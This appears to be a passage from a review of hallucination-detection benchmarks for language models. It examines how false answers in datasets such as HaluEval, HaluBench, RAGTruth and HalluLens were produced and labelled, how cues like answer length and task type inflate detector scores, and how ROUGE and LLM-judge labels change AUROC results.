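One of Bang and colleagues' own tests uses prompts about things that do not exist, such as "the printer from the JetPrintIMIO brand" or an animal called Penapis lusitanica. The model should decline to describe them, and they count a false acceptance if it does not. Software generates new questions for each evaluation so that developers cannot train on them.

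Every false acceptance is a fabrication, because the model must have invented any specifics it gives about the printer. Fabrications were easy to collect from some of the 13 models tested and scarce from others. The false acceptance rate was 86.4% for Mistral-7B, 42.3% for GPT-4o and 6.9% for Llama-3.1-405B. Llama's low rate partly reflects a general tendency to refuse, since it also declined 56.8% of questions in another test where the answers were in Wikipedia.

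However, this test is poorly suited to evaluating detectors on its own. The only correct responses are refusals, so a detector only has to tell "I'm not aware of that brand" apart from a paragraph about printers, and searching for a few stock phrases might be enough. If researchers leave refusals out, as in OpenHalDet, they have no correct answers left and cannot calculate an AUROC. They would need to add questions about real printers and animals and collect correct answers to those. The real names should be about as obscure as the invented ones sound, because otherwise a detector could succeed by recognising unfamiliar names.

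### Short factual questions: SimpleQA and TriviaQA

SimpleQA has 4,326 curated questions with answers of one to three words, according to the benchmark comparison in *ReFACT* (Wang, Preiß and colleagues, 2025). In both SimpleQA and TriviaQA, the tested model produces the false answers, and answers are usually labeled only as correct or false.

HalluLens contains a similar set of questions, PreciseWikiQA. One of them, about a George Harrison album, is "Who played flute on 'Living in the Material World'". A wrong name could come from a knowledge gap, an error despite knowledge or a mistake in the training text, but all three get the same label. Telling them apart requires further tests on the same model, such as Kim and colleagues' rewordings.

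PreciseWikiQA tries to exclude one of these causes. Software generates its 5,000 questions from Wikipedia pages. Bang and colleagues assume that most advanced models were trained on Wikipedia, so they attribute wrong answers to modelling errors rather than to unseen data. But a model can train on a page without learning every fact on it. GPT-4o gave wrong answers to 45% of the questions it attempted, and many of these could still be knowledge-gap errors.

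Bang and colleagues estimate the questions' difficulty by dividing the pages into ten groups according to how central they are in Wikipedia's network of links, which they use as a proxy for how often the content appears in training data. They draw 500 pages from each group. Errors on the most obscure pages are more likely to be knowledge gaps than errors on the most central ones, but a page's group doesn't establish whether a particular error is a knowledge gap.

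An apparent error can also come from an ambiguous question. "Who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951?" has two defensible answers: President Truman, who dismissed him, and Matthew Ridgway, who took over his command. A model that gives one when the answer key has the other would appear to be wrong. Bang and colleagues checked a subset of the automatically generated reference answers and found that 2.8% were wrong.

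GPT-4o's 45% error rate suggests that short factual questions still produced many errors for detectors to find in 2024. Its successors may make far fewer, and the rate depends on how obscure the questions are, so it can't be used to estimate a 2026 model's error rate on SimpleQA. Much of the research on detectors avoids the risk of having too few errors by using small open-weight models, such as those Simhi and colleagues tested, which make more.

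### Falsehoods written to order: HaluEval and HaluBench

*HaluEval* (2023) contains 35,000 samples, most of which are false answers that ChatGPT generated on request. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM–Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) reports that ChatGPT was instructed to "write a hallucinated answer that sounds plausible but is factually incorrect". *HaluEval* used two such methods to vary the samples, then kept the ones that were hardest to recognise as hallucinations. A separate part contains ordinary ChatGPT replies to users' queries, which people checked for hallucinations. Both parts use binary labels.

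In one item, a passage describes two skyscrapers in New York City, 750 Seventh Avenue and 101 Park Avenue. The question is which city they are in, and the supplied answer is "Albany, New York". ChatGPT gave this wrong answer because someone asked it for one. The error isn't a popular belief, and it can't come from a knowledge gap, since the passage gives the correct city. A detector that flags it may be useful, but this is little evidence of how well it catches the mistakes a model makes when trying to answer correctly.

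(HaluEval 2.0 is a different benchmark with a similar name. An appendix to *HalluLens* describes it as 8,770 questions in five domains, chosen partly because models are likely to hallucinate on them.)

HaluBench reuses part of HaluEval. Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024), in *Lynx*, assembled about 15,000 samples, each with a document, a question, an answer and a binary label for whether the document supports the answer. Accounts of the benchmark differ on whether a model generated the answers freely, but Ravi and colleagues' own description settles the matter. For the most part, it did not:

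| Part of HaluBench | Samples | Origin of the false answers |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval questions | 10,000 | ChatGPT, told to write false answers |
| FinanceBench, DROP, COVID-QA and PubMedQA | 1,000 each | GPT-4o, told to change a correct answer subtly |
| RAGTruth | 900 | Models' ordinary output (160 false answers) |

The four sets in the middle row contain 2,000 false answers. Half of the HaluEval samples may also be false, which would fit Ravi and colleagues' description of HaluBench as balanced. If so, only about 160 of some 7,160 false answers, or 2%, arose without anyone asking for a false answer.

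The rewritten answers can be very subtle. For example, a passage from DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset, describes an American football game in which the Chiefs kicked a 42-yard field goal and the Rams kicked a 41-yard one. The question is which team kicked the longest field goal, and the false answer is "Rams". Experts who checked 200 samples agreed with 94% of the labels, so the edits generally produce errors.

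Ravi and colleagues' own detector, Lynx, offers some evidence on whether these errors resemble natural ones. They made it by training Llama-3-70B on 2,400 examples, half of them with rewritten answers. Its accuracy rose from 69.4% to 86.4% on DROP and from 85.0% to 97.5% on COVID-QA. On RAGTruth it fell from 83.8% to 80.2%, even though a quarter of the training examples came from that dataset. With 900 samples, the drop is near the limit of what chance could produce, but there is no sign of the large gains seen on rewritten answers. Since 740 of the 900 RAGTruth answers are faithful, a program that approved every answer would have scored 82.2%, which is better than Lynx.

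ReFACT also contains deliberately created errors, but it starts from human text. Wang and colleagues took answers from Reddit's science forum and had a language model either negate a claim or replace a term, for example changing "your DNA" to "your RNA". Human annotators then kept only coherent answers that were scientifically wrong. Each of the 1,001 samples is labelled with the error's location and the type of edit that produced it. They call the results "scientific confabulations", but the label identifies only the editing method, not what a model knows or whether people commonly believe the claim.

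### Labels for the type of error: FAVA and HAD

Two benchmarks separate invented content from other factual errors. FAVA-Bench, which Mishra and colleagues released in 2024, has about 1,000 samples with the false parts of each text marked. Belikova and Rykov list its six labels as entity, relation, contradictory, invented, subjective and unverifiable. Writing "Albany" instead of "New York City" would presumably be an entity error, because Albany is a real city but the wrong one, while a description of JetPrintIMIO's printers would be "invented".

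The source of FAVA-Bench's errors is less clear. Belikova and Rykov class the benchmark as synthetic and say that its builders injected the errors. Wang and colleagues list its source as "model outputs", and Ren and colleagues group it with benchmarks that collect models' responses and then look for errors. These descriptions may refer to different parts of the project, since Mishra and colleagues also trained a detector, which needs its own training data. Until users have checked where the errors in the released data come from, they can't safely treat results on FAVA-Bench as results on natural fabrications.

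Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HAD*, distinguish 11 types of hallucination, seven of faithfulness and four of factuality. The factual types are:

- Factual recall error: an incorrect fact that the model failed to recall or access accurately.
- Factual inference error: a fact that the answer misinterprets or leaves incomplete, such as a confusion between two people or periods.
- Fabricated entity: a name, concept or object with no basis in the real world.
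- Fictional attribution: an invented claim or quotation about a real entity.

Two of the error types, fabricated entities and fictional attributions, roughly cover fabrications. Misconceptions have no type of their own, so the claim about broken mirrors would probably count as a factual recall error, like any other wrong fact.

The test set, HADTest, has 2,248 samples, half of them correct. To produce the false half, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o insert an error of a specified type into correct outputs. Two annotators checked each of the 1,240 candidates. About two-thirds passed, and the annotators edited some of the rest until they qualified, for a total of 1,124. In the paper's example of a factual recall error, the answer to a request for three pre-trained language models lists TF-IDF, a formula for weighting words, alongside BERT and GPT-2.

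The name "factual recall error" is misleading for these data. GPT-4o inserted the errors on request and did not fail to recall anything, so the label can describe only what the text looks like. HADTest can test whether a detector detects invented entities more readily than wrong facts, but not whether it can identify missing knowledge.

Labelling errors by type can reveal weaknesses that a single score does not show. Xu and colleagues' own 14-billion-parameter detector correctly separated false from correct samples 89.1% of the time. But its F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was only 35.9% for factual recall errors and 26.9% for factual inference errors, because it often labelled them as "no hallucination". Xu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the detector's lack of background knowledge.

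### Errors from real conversations: AuthenHallu

Ren and colleagues' benchmark, AuthenHallu, avoids prompted errors altogether. They took 400 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real chats between people and language models from April to August 2023. Each conversation has two exchanges, giving 800 query-response pairs. Human annotators found errors in 251 of these pairs (31.4%).

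However, they define error broadly. Of 800 pairs, they labelled 157 (19.6%) as having a response that conflicts with facts, 85 with the user's input, and 9 with the conversation's context. One response in the second group answers a request for instructions on making amphetamines with a general introduction to the drug. That isn't what the user asked for, but a response can get this label without making a false statement.

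None of the labels identifies a fabrication or a misconception. In one pair, a user asks whether an object that falls from 100 metres hits the ground with the same energy as an object gains when lifted to that height. The model gives the same formula for both energies but concludes that they differ. The error might be a common misunderstanding of physics or a slip in reasoning, and the label "fact-conflicting" covers both.

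Ren and colleagues may also have removed many fabrications when they selected conversations. The publishers of the original collection had redacted details such as personal names to protect privacy, and Ren and colleagues excluded every conversation with a redaction, about 26% of the total. As a result, conversations about named people, where a model could invent a biography or a quotation, are probably under-represented. Ren and colleagues also excluded stories, code and anything not in English.

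Three annotators labelled the first 200 conversations in AuthenHallu, with moderate agreement (0.591 on Fleiss's kappa, a measure like Cohen's kappa for more than two people), and one of them labelled the other 200 alone. The errors are natural, but they come from 2023 models. For current use, AuthenHallu's collection method is the most useful part to copy, with an added label for the type of factual error.

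### Why RAGTruth cannot answer the question

RAGTruth also contains natural errors. It has about 18,000 responses from several language models, and annotators marked the words that a source document does not support. Belikova and Rykov list its four labels as evident conflict, subtle conflict, evident baseless information and subtle baseless information.

The label "baseless information" means only that the document doesn't contain the statement, which may be true rather than fabricated. These labels measure faithfulness to the document, as in the example of the album *1989*, so they can't distinguish fabrications from misconceptions, or even false statements from true ones.

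The same limitation applies to HaluBench, which shares this definition, and to FaithBench, a set of annotated summaries. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) found that no existing benchmark had all the properties they wanted. They named the lack of long source documents and of realistic labelling errors as the two largest gaps. Their dataset, TRIVIA+, has both, but it also tests answers against supplied documents.

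### Why no fixed dataset can label a knowledge gap

An annotator can tell that JetPrintIMIO does not exist, or that many people believe broken mirrors bring bad luck, without knowing which model wrote the answer. Labels for fabrications and misconceptions therefore remain valid for any model. Knowledge gaps are different because one model may easily answer a question that another cannot, so no single label for that question can be right for both.

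On PreciseWikiQA, GPT-4o answered 52.6% of the questions correctly and Qwen2.5-7B answered 12.7%, although both attempted most of them. If a dataset labelled the questions Qwen fails as "unknown", many of those labels would be wrong for GPT-4o. The labels can also go out of date, because a new version of the same model may correctly answer questions that the earlier one failed.

These errors are even harder to tell apart when a benchmark supplies the answers. If GPT-4o wrote a false answer on request and researchers then show it to Llama, neither model's lack of knowledge caused the error. Researchers can still test whether Llama knows the correct fact, but this shows only how hard the answer is for Llama to judge, not why it is false.

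Some benchmark designs come close to telling fabrications from misconceptions. PsiloQA, another benchmark in Belikova and Rykov's survey, has models answer questions without the document they need, but a model may have learned the fact elsewhere. Questions about events after a model's training data ends would ask for facts that model hasn't learned, but later models train on newer text. Only questions about things that don't exist work for every model, and they are an extreme case because there is no correct description to learn. For ordinary facts, a benchmark can supply the questions and a procedure for telling the errors apart, but researchers have to run that procedure on each model they test.

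### What each benchmark identifies

No benchmark in the table identifies both fabrications and misconceptions. To compare a detector's performance on the two, researchers have to combine datasets, for example TruthfulQA with HalluLens's invented entities. The questions then differ in style, subject and answer length as well as in the type of error, and any of these could explain a difference in the detector's scores. A fairer test would put both kinds of error in one dataset, with questions of the same form and answers from the same model.

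In the table, "by design" means the questions or supplied answers target the error type, and "by annotation" means a label identifies it.

| Benchmark | Who or what produces the false answers | Fabrications | Misconceptions | Knowledge gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | The tested model, or supplied references | Not at all | By design | Not at all |
| HalluLens, invented entities | The tested model | By design | Not at all | By design, but only for things no model could know |
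| HalluLens, PreciseWikiQA | The tested model | Not at all | Not at all | Not at all; difficulty levels give a hint |
| SimpleQA and TriviaQA | The tested model | Not at all | Not at all | Not at all |
| HaluEval | Mostly ChatGPT, on request | Not at all | Not at all | Not at all |
| HaluBench | Mostly ChatGPT and GPT-4o, on request | Not at all | Not at all | Not at all |
| ReFACT | A language model that edits human answers | Not at all | Not at all | Not at all |
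| FAVA-Bench | Accounts differ | By annotation ("invented") | Not at all | Not at all |
| HADTest | GPT-4o, on request | By annotation (two types) | Not at all | Not at all, despite the "factual recall error" label |
| AuthenHallu | Chatbots in real use in 2023 | Not at all | Not at all | Not at all |
| RAGTruth | Several models, working from documents | Not at all | Not at all | Not at all |

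## How much of a detector's score comes from the way the benchmark was built?

In HaluEval, ChatGPT wrote most of the false answers on request, while the correct ones came from HotpotQA, an older collection of questions. If ChatGPT's answers tend to be longer or to use different words, a detector can score well by recognising their style rather than judging whether they are true. People rarely ask deployed models to write false answers, so these differences in style may be missing when the detector is in use.

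Length is the easiest cue to check. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a re-evaluation of hallucination detectors, found that wrong answers in *HaluEval* tend to be longer, and that simple length statistics often match or beat more complex detectors. HaluEval's instructions limited ChatGPT's false answers to about five words more than the right answer, but right answers in HotpotQA can be very short. For example, where the right answer is "Conservative", a false answer of six words would still have met the limit.

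ChatGPT classified only 62.6% of HaluEval's question-answering items correctly, but the answers may still contain a cue that a trained probe could easily pick up. ChatGPT had to judge each answer from a prompt, whereas a probe trains on many labelled answers and can learn any difference that correlates with the label.

Answer length can be a very strong cue. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) examined 15,443 pairs of answers to questions about financial filings. Hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and faithful ones 35.0. No hallucinated answer had fewer than 28 words, so a detector could correctly label every shorter answer faithful just by counting words. Flagging every answer above 55 words would catch about three-quarters of the hallucinated answers and wrongly flag fewer than half of the faithful ones.

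Length can also be a real warning sign. *HalluCXR* (2026) tested chest X-ray descriptions that models wrote themselves. A classifier given only the length of a description reached an AUROC of 0.843, and adding features such as the model's confidence and the question type raised it only to 0.858. Longer descriptions presumably contain more claims that could be wrong. This would remain true in a hospital, whereas an artifact of the benchmark would disappear in ordinary use.

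### PARALLAX and its text-only control

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tried to measure how much of detectors' scores such cues explain. They tested 22 detectors on six datasets and 12 open-weight models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran all 22 detectors on only one model, Llama-3.3-70B. On the other 11, they ran a handful of detectors on two datasets, so any conclusion about detectors as a whole is based on one model.

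They compared the detectors with a text-only control, which sees the wording of answers but no probabilities or activations.

| Dataset | Supplied or live answers, according to Hussain and Kantarcioglu | AUROC of the text-only control |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Supplied | 0.98 |
| Legal (questions about court cases) | Supplied | 0.89 |
| HaluBench | Live | 0.77 |
| MedHallu (medical questions) | Supplied | 0.71 |
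| TruthfulQA | Supplied | 0.69 |
| RAGTruth | Live | Not calculated |

If a detector does no better than the control, its score is no evidence that it detects anything beyond wording. Hussain and Kantarcioglu therefore flag any result within 0.05 of the control's AUROC on the same dataset.

On HaluEval, six of the 22 detectors scored above 0.85, while 15 scored between 0.43 and 0.58. So even a strong cue raises the scores of only those detectors that can pick it up, which means it can also change which detector looks best.

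The most direct evidence comes from a test that Hussain and Kantarcioglu repeated with live answers. Their probe, DRIFT, which measures how activations change between a model's upper layers, scored 0.96 on HaluEval's supplied answers but only 0.62 on the live ones. They attribute the drop to the artifact.

That is plausible, but the rerun changed more than the style of the false answers. A model's own mistakes may be subtler than ChatGPT's inventions, and live answers need new labels, which may be less accurate. The paper gives no sample size, confidence interval or source of labels for the rerun. A cleaner test would keep the questions and correct answers fixed, and compare the false answers ChatGPT was asked to write with the tested model's own mistakes.

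### What does the control measure?

The paper defines the control by this formula:

score = cos( tfidf(false answer), tfidf(reference answer) )

TF-IDF turns a text into a list of numbers, one for each word, with larger numbers for words that are rare elsewhere. The cosine of two such lists measures how much the texts overlap, from 0 for no shared words to 1 for the same words in the same proportions. One HaluEval question has the right answer "U.S. Highway 60" and the false answer "U.S. Highway 70". If every word had equal weight, these answers would score 0.67 because they share two of their three words.

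This number describes the pair, but an AUROC requires a separate score for each answer. If both answers in every pair received their pair's number (0.67 in this case), the false and correct answers would have identical sets of scores, and the AUROC would be exactly 0.5.

The software may have compared each answer with the reference. The correct answer would then match itself perfectly, and nearly every false answer would score lower. But this would separate the answers almost perfectly on any dataset of such pairs, which doesn't fit the 0.69 on TruthfulQA. Comparing the control with the detectors would also be unfair, because only the control would use the answer key. Neither 0.98 nor 0.69 follows from the formula, so one would have to read the code to find out what the control did.

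A usable control would train a simple classifier on single answers, without the reference, and test it on answers to other questions. Alex Turner's decision tree for the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA comes closer to this because it used surface features of the options.

Even with a better control, the flagging rule could not prove that a detector uses the same cue as the control. Two detectors with the same AUROC can rank the answers differently, so a score close to the control's is only a reason for suspicion. It would be more informative to add the detector's score to a classifier that uses only the text features and measure how much the AUROC rises.

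### Numbers in PARALLAX that disagree

The main results table lists DRIFT's 0.96 on HaluEval as the best "artifact-free" result, even though it is only 0.02 below the control, well inside the flagging margin. The same table flags a close variant of DRIFT that scored 0.95. DRIFT's scores also differ between tables. A separate verification table gives it 0.91 on HaluEval, and 0.89 on MedHallu where the main table has 0.55. The table on transfer between datasets gives 0.64 for HaluEval and 0.40 for MedHallu. These scores may come from different versions of the experiment, but the paper doesn't explain the differences.

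There is a similar conflict over RAGTruth. Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on it, and that none significantly exceeded chance. Their table contains a 0.78, for a detector based on how much activations vary between samples, and a 0.39, for a probe called PRISM. They say they held out 20% of each dataset for testing, which would be 100 RAGTruth answers. On a test set that small, chance alone can produce anything from about 0.38 to 0.62, so the 0.39 is unremarkable, but the 0.78 is far too high to dismiss. (Their confidence intervals for other datasets are so narrow that they seem to have scored all the answers. If they did so here too, even 0.39 would be too low for chance.)

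The division into supplied and live answers is also unreliable. Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat HaluBench as live, although Ravi and colleagues built it mostly from deliberately written false answers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report in a figure that the control scores about 0.50 on live datasets, but their table lists 0.77 for HaluBench. This matters because the best results they consider genuine, two probes with an AUROC of 0.91, come from HaluBench.

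RAGTruth's errors are natural, but they come from six older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, none of which is among the 12 that Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested. Llama-3.3-70B is given these answers, so its activations show how it processes another model's text. Near-chance scores on RAGTruth therefore don't show how well the same detectors would do on Llama-3.3-70B's own mistakes. The HaluEval rerun seems to be the only experiment in the paper in which the tested model generates its own answers.

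The supplied answers may also have been unusually easy. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe HaluEval as showing the model a correct and a false answer in the same prompt. HaluEval's own test shows only one of the two, chosen at random. If they did put both answers in the prompt, part of the artifact comes from their format rather than the dataset.

The weak detectors' scores may also be unreliable. According to an appendix, all text was generated with greedy decoding, which returns the same answer every time, but several of the detectors need ten different samples. The appendix may be wrong, since the methods section describes random samples. If the appendix is right, SelfCheckGPT's low scores, between 0.43 and 0.56, don't measure how well that method detects hallucinations.

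The finding that live answers are harder for detectors than HaluEval's supplied ones may well be correct. But 0.34 is not a reliable estimate of how much the artifact contributes, and the paper can't show which detectors work without the artifact.

### Inventions by a person, a model and HaluEval

Marín compared false answers from three sources. One person without expert knowledge answered 212 questions from memory, inventing what they didn't know. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was then asked to write plausible false answers to the same questions. The third set was a random sample of 500 pairs from HaluEval. The person's answers averaged 57 words and the correct ones 56, so length did little to distinguish them.

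The test used sentence encoders to measure the distance between each answer and the question. A pair counted as detected if the correct answer was closer to the question than the false one, which would happen half the time by chance. This is easier than a real detector's task because the method always has the correct answer for comparison. The ranges below cover four encoders.

| Source of the false answers | Pairs detected | Average similarity of false and correct answers |
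|---|---|---|
| One person, from memory | 69–78% | 0.72–0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, on request | 73–76% | 0.86–0.96 |
| HaluEval (other questions) | 88–97% | 0.10–0.78 |

An entailment classifier showed the same gap, with an AUROC of 0.748 on HaluEval and 0.536 on the person's answers. Marín concludes that a method that scores 95% on HaluEval is most likely detecting traces of the instruction to write something false.

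The middle row makes this doubtful. Claude also wrote false answers on request, yet they were about as hard to detect as the person's, so this test found no sign that the instruction itself leaves a trace. The gap more likely comes from something particular to HaluEval, such as its short answers, its questions or the 2023 model that wrote it.

It could even come from a mistake in the sample. With two of the encoders, HaluEval's false and correct answers have an average similarity of only 0.10 or 0.11, about what one would expect from unrelated texts. But "U.S. Highway 60" and "U.S. Highway 70" are related, and the false answer about two skyscrapers in Albany repeats most of the question. The software may have matched false answers with the wrong questions, which would make them very easy to detect. Rerunning the comparison on correctly matched pairs would settle this.

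The detection rate for the person's answers may partly reflect that person's habits, which could make the answers easier or harder to detect than other people's. The choice of subjects also matters, because the rate was 56.9% in fields where answers follow a template and 87.8% in fields where answers explain how the world works. Programming, where many answers follow a template, accounts for 65 of the 212 questions. A different mix of subjects could therefore change the average substantially, although even the rate in the easier fields is just below HaluEval's 88–97%.

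### When the task predicts the label

Using natural errors, which models make without being told to, doesn't guarantee a fair test either. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found a shortcut in RAGTruth, a benchmark that contains such errors.

RAGTruth combines three tasks: answering questions, summarising news, and describing a business from structured JSON data. The business descriptions contain unsupported content far more often. For Llama 2 7B, annotators found it in 86% of the descriptions, compared with 52% of the answers and 46% of the summaries. A detector can therefore score well on the pooled data just by recognising which task a response comes from.

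Dubanowska and colleagues wrote a rule that flags every business description and nothing else. It scored an AUROC of 0.712. Two versions of ReDeEP, a leading detector that compares how much a model draws on the document with how much it draws on its learned knowledge, scored 0.733 and 0.746.

The rule's score follows from the composition of the test set. The reported results are consistent with 150 answers per task, with hallucinations in 123 business descriptions, 52 answers to questions and 51 summaries. The rule flags all 150 business descriptions, which make up 123 of the 226 hallucinated answers (54%) and 27 of the 224 supported ones (12%). For a yes-or-no rule, the AUROC is the average of recall and the share of supported answers left unflagged. Here, the average of 54% and 88% gives an AUROC of 0.71.

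Could a detector that reads activations recognise the task? Dubanowska and colleagues trained a linear probe to identify the JSON task from Llama 2's last layer, and it did so perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0. This shows that the cue is available to such detectors, though not that ReDeEP uses it. Scoring each task separately is a better test, because the task is then the same for every answer:

| Detector, on Llama 2 7B | Questions | Business descriptions | Summaries | All tasks pooled |
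|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every business description | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| ReDeEP (first version) | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| SAPLMA | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Linear probe | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

All three real detectors score higher on the pooled data than on any single task. ReDeEP's 0.40 is compatible with chance because there are only 27 supported descriptions to compare against, so it doesn't establish that the ranking is reversed.

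Some signal remains. The simple linear probe beats ReDeEP and SAPLMA on every task, although its scores come from the best-performing layer, and choosing the layer this way tends to inflate them. When Dubanowska and colleagues trained and tested a linear probe on one task at a time, using the layer that had worked best on the pooled data, it scored between 0.56 and 0.60.

Little of this carried over to other data. Linear probes trained on one RAGTruth task scored between 0.45 and 0.56 on the other tasks. A linear probe trained on all of RAGTruth scored 0.51 on answers to SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. On a third dataset, Dolly, ReDeEP scored 0.62 with settings chosen for Dolly but 0.50 with settings chosen for RAGTruth. Losing a shortcut would explain these drops, but so would a change in the kind of error or in the labels. People labelled the RAGTruth answers, whereas a judge model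 labelled the SQuAD answers by comparing them with reference answers.

Dubanowska and colleagues point out that the problem is the pooled score, not RAGTruth, whose builders reported each task separately. The shortcut may also help explain the low scores in PARALLAX, where Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe their RAGTruth sample as news and questions. If they left out the business descriptions, they removed the shortcut, which could be one reason SAPLMA scored 0.46 in their test and 0.75 on the pooled data here.

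### Which controls expose a shortcut?

Splitting the results by task takes little effort and exposed the problem in RAGTruth. Researchers can also split results by answer length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) divided answers into four equal groups by length and reported AUROCs between 0.955 and 0.980 for its detector in every group. A detector that relied on length alone would fall towards 0.5 in groups where all answers are about equally long. The check is weaker for the longest group, where answers still vary widely in length, from 174 to 853 characters. In the longest tenth of all answers, the AUROC was 0.865, with a wide margin of error because there were only 31 answers.

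Another option is to measure how strongly the detector's score correlates with answer length among answers with the same label. *The First Token Knows* (2026) did this for a detector based on the model's confidence in the first token of its answer. On PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and obscure things, the correlation with length was between −0.13 and −0.16, and it fell almost to zero after controlling for correctness. On TriviaQA, the correlation for Llama weakened only from −0.23 to −0.18, so the detector's score still depended slightly on length itself.

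Neither check would reveal a cue in the wording. To find one, researchers need a classifier trained only on the answer text. It should be simple, because a large language model might succeed by using facts learned in training rather than an artifact of the benchmark. Researchers should also train the classifier separately on each dataset, since the cue can change direction. False answers tend to be longer than truthful ones in HaluEval but shorter in TruthfulQA.

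Live answers remove the difference in authorship, but cues in the questions remain. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) gives the example of a model that knows little history but knows about Abraham Lincoln. A detector that has learned to flag answers to history questions would flag the model's answers about Lincoln too. It could still score well on a mixed dataset without any information about whether the model knows a particular fact. The score of a classifier that is given only the question shows how well a detector can do from these cues alone. The paper also proposes AQE, a measure that estimates the combined effect of such cues without having to identify each one.

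Testing on a dataset that played no part in training or tuning, as Dubanowska and colleagues recommend, can show that a detector relies on cues nobody thought to check for. But if false answers are longer than true ones in both datasets, a detector that relies on length will still pass. A detector can also fail without relying on such cues, for example if it learned to recognise invented sources and the new dataset consists of misconceptions.

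Passing all of these controls would rule out the tested cues only for the errors in that dataset, so the detector might still fail on other kinds of error. If all the false answers in the dataset are fabrications, for example, the detector could pass every control and still miss every misconception.

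## Who decides that an answer is wrong, and how far does that move the scores?

AUROC compares a detector's scores with labels, so mistakes in the labels change the result even if the detector stays the same. With live answers, researchers have to label thousands of new texts for every model they test. They usually do this with a string comparison or another language model.

The strictest rule is exact match, which accepts an answer only if it is identical to a reference answer. It works when the model has learned from examples to reply with only a name or date, as in HACK. If a model instead writes "Robert Downey Jr. played the role of Tony Stark" and the reference is "Robert Downey Jr.", exact match marks this correct answer wrong.

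ROUGE, a family of measures developed for evaluating summaries, gives credit for partial overlap between an answer and the reference. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, even if other words come between them. Dividing the length of that sequence by the number of words in the answer gives precision, dividing it by the number in the reference gives recall, and the score is their harmonic mean (F1). Researchers then choose a threshold, often 0.3, and label as wrong every answer that scores below it.

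One of the examples in *The Illusion of Progress* asks when *Pride and Prejudice* was written. The reference is "1813", and the model answers "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The texts share one word, the answer has twelve and the reference has one:

F1 = 2 × (1/12 × 1) / (1/12 + 1) = 2/13 = 0.15

ROUGE can label a correct answer wrong. "Elevation" scores 0 against the reference "relief", although either is a fair answer to what a topographic map shows. ROUGE can also pass a wrong answer, such as "23 episodes", which scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes".

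The first example illustrates a general problem with single-word references. An answer of n words that contains the reference once scores 2/(n + 1), which is below 0.3 when n is at least six, so ROUGE labels every answer that long wrong, even if it is correct.

### Replacing ROUGE with a judge

*The Illusion of Progress* tested how much this matters for detectors. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answered 3,610 questions from NQ-Open (a version of Natural Questions), 3,842 from TriviaQA and 4,150 from SQuAD. Each answer got one label from ROUGE-L and another from GPT-4o-mini, which saw the question, the reference and the answer. The prompt asked for brief answers, but the models often gave longer ones. On NQ-Open, ROUGE-L marked 7.8% of Mistral's answers correct, while GPT-4o-mini marked 39.0% correct.

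The table gives AUROCs on NQ-Open when the prompt contained no example answers.

| Detector | Mistral, ROUGE labels | Mistral, judge labels | Llama, ROUGE labels | Llama, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.709 | 0.700 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.778 | 0.742 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 | 0.816 | 0.686 |
| Length of the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 | 0.834 | 0.616 |

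The paper's headline drop of up to 45.9% is for perplexity with Mistral, in the first row, and is the largest among the established detectors. The paper divides the difference by the lower score. As a share of the original 0.852, the drop is 31%. With Llama, perplexity's score hardly changed on NQ-Open, and on TriviaQA it rose from 0.733 to 0.789 under the judge's labels.

The choice of labels also changes which detector looks better. On Mistral's answers, perplexity scores higher than semantic entropy with ROUGE labels but 0.145 lower with the judge's labels. The paper reports a correlation of 0.55 between the two sets of AUROCs for Mistral. The 18 Mistral scores in its main table give about 0.74, so the 0.55 probably includes other runs. At either value, a good score with ROUGE labels does not reliably predict a good score with a judge's labels.

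### Was the judge right?

To check the judge, three volunteers labelled 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers, with good agreement (a kappa of 0.799). The paper gives only summary figures, but the following counts reproduce all of them:

| | 70 answers that people called wrong | 130 answers that people called correct |
|---|---|---|
| Judge labels wrong | 67 | 24 |
| ROUGE labels wrong | 67 | 100 |

The judge agreed with people on 173 of the 200 answers and ROUGE on 97. Most of the judge's mistakes were too strict, not too lenient. These rates don't apply to ordinary answers, because the researchers deliberately picked many answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed. (An appendix implies that all 200 were disagreements, but that can't be true if both caught 67 of the same 70 wrong answers.)

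Judges do better on easier material. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a judge with access to the correct answers agreed with one human annotator on 98% to 100% of short answers, depending on the type of question. *The Illusion of Progress* also cites *Judging the Judges* (2024) as evidence that judges agree with people, but that study deliberately used a simple task on which people agree with each other. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluation pipelines still treat a judge's labels as ground truth or correct them only by rules of thumb.

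The counts also help explain why ROUGE made detectors look better. Let *a* be the share of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong, and *b* the share of answers labelled correct that are really wrong. If the labelling mistakes have nothing to do with the detector's scores, then

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

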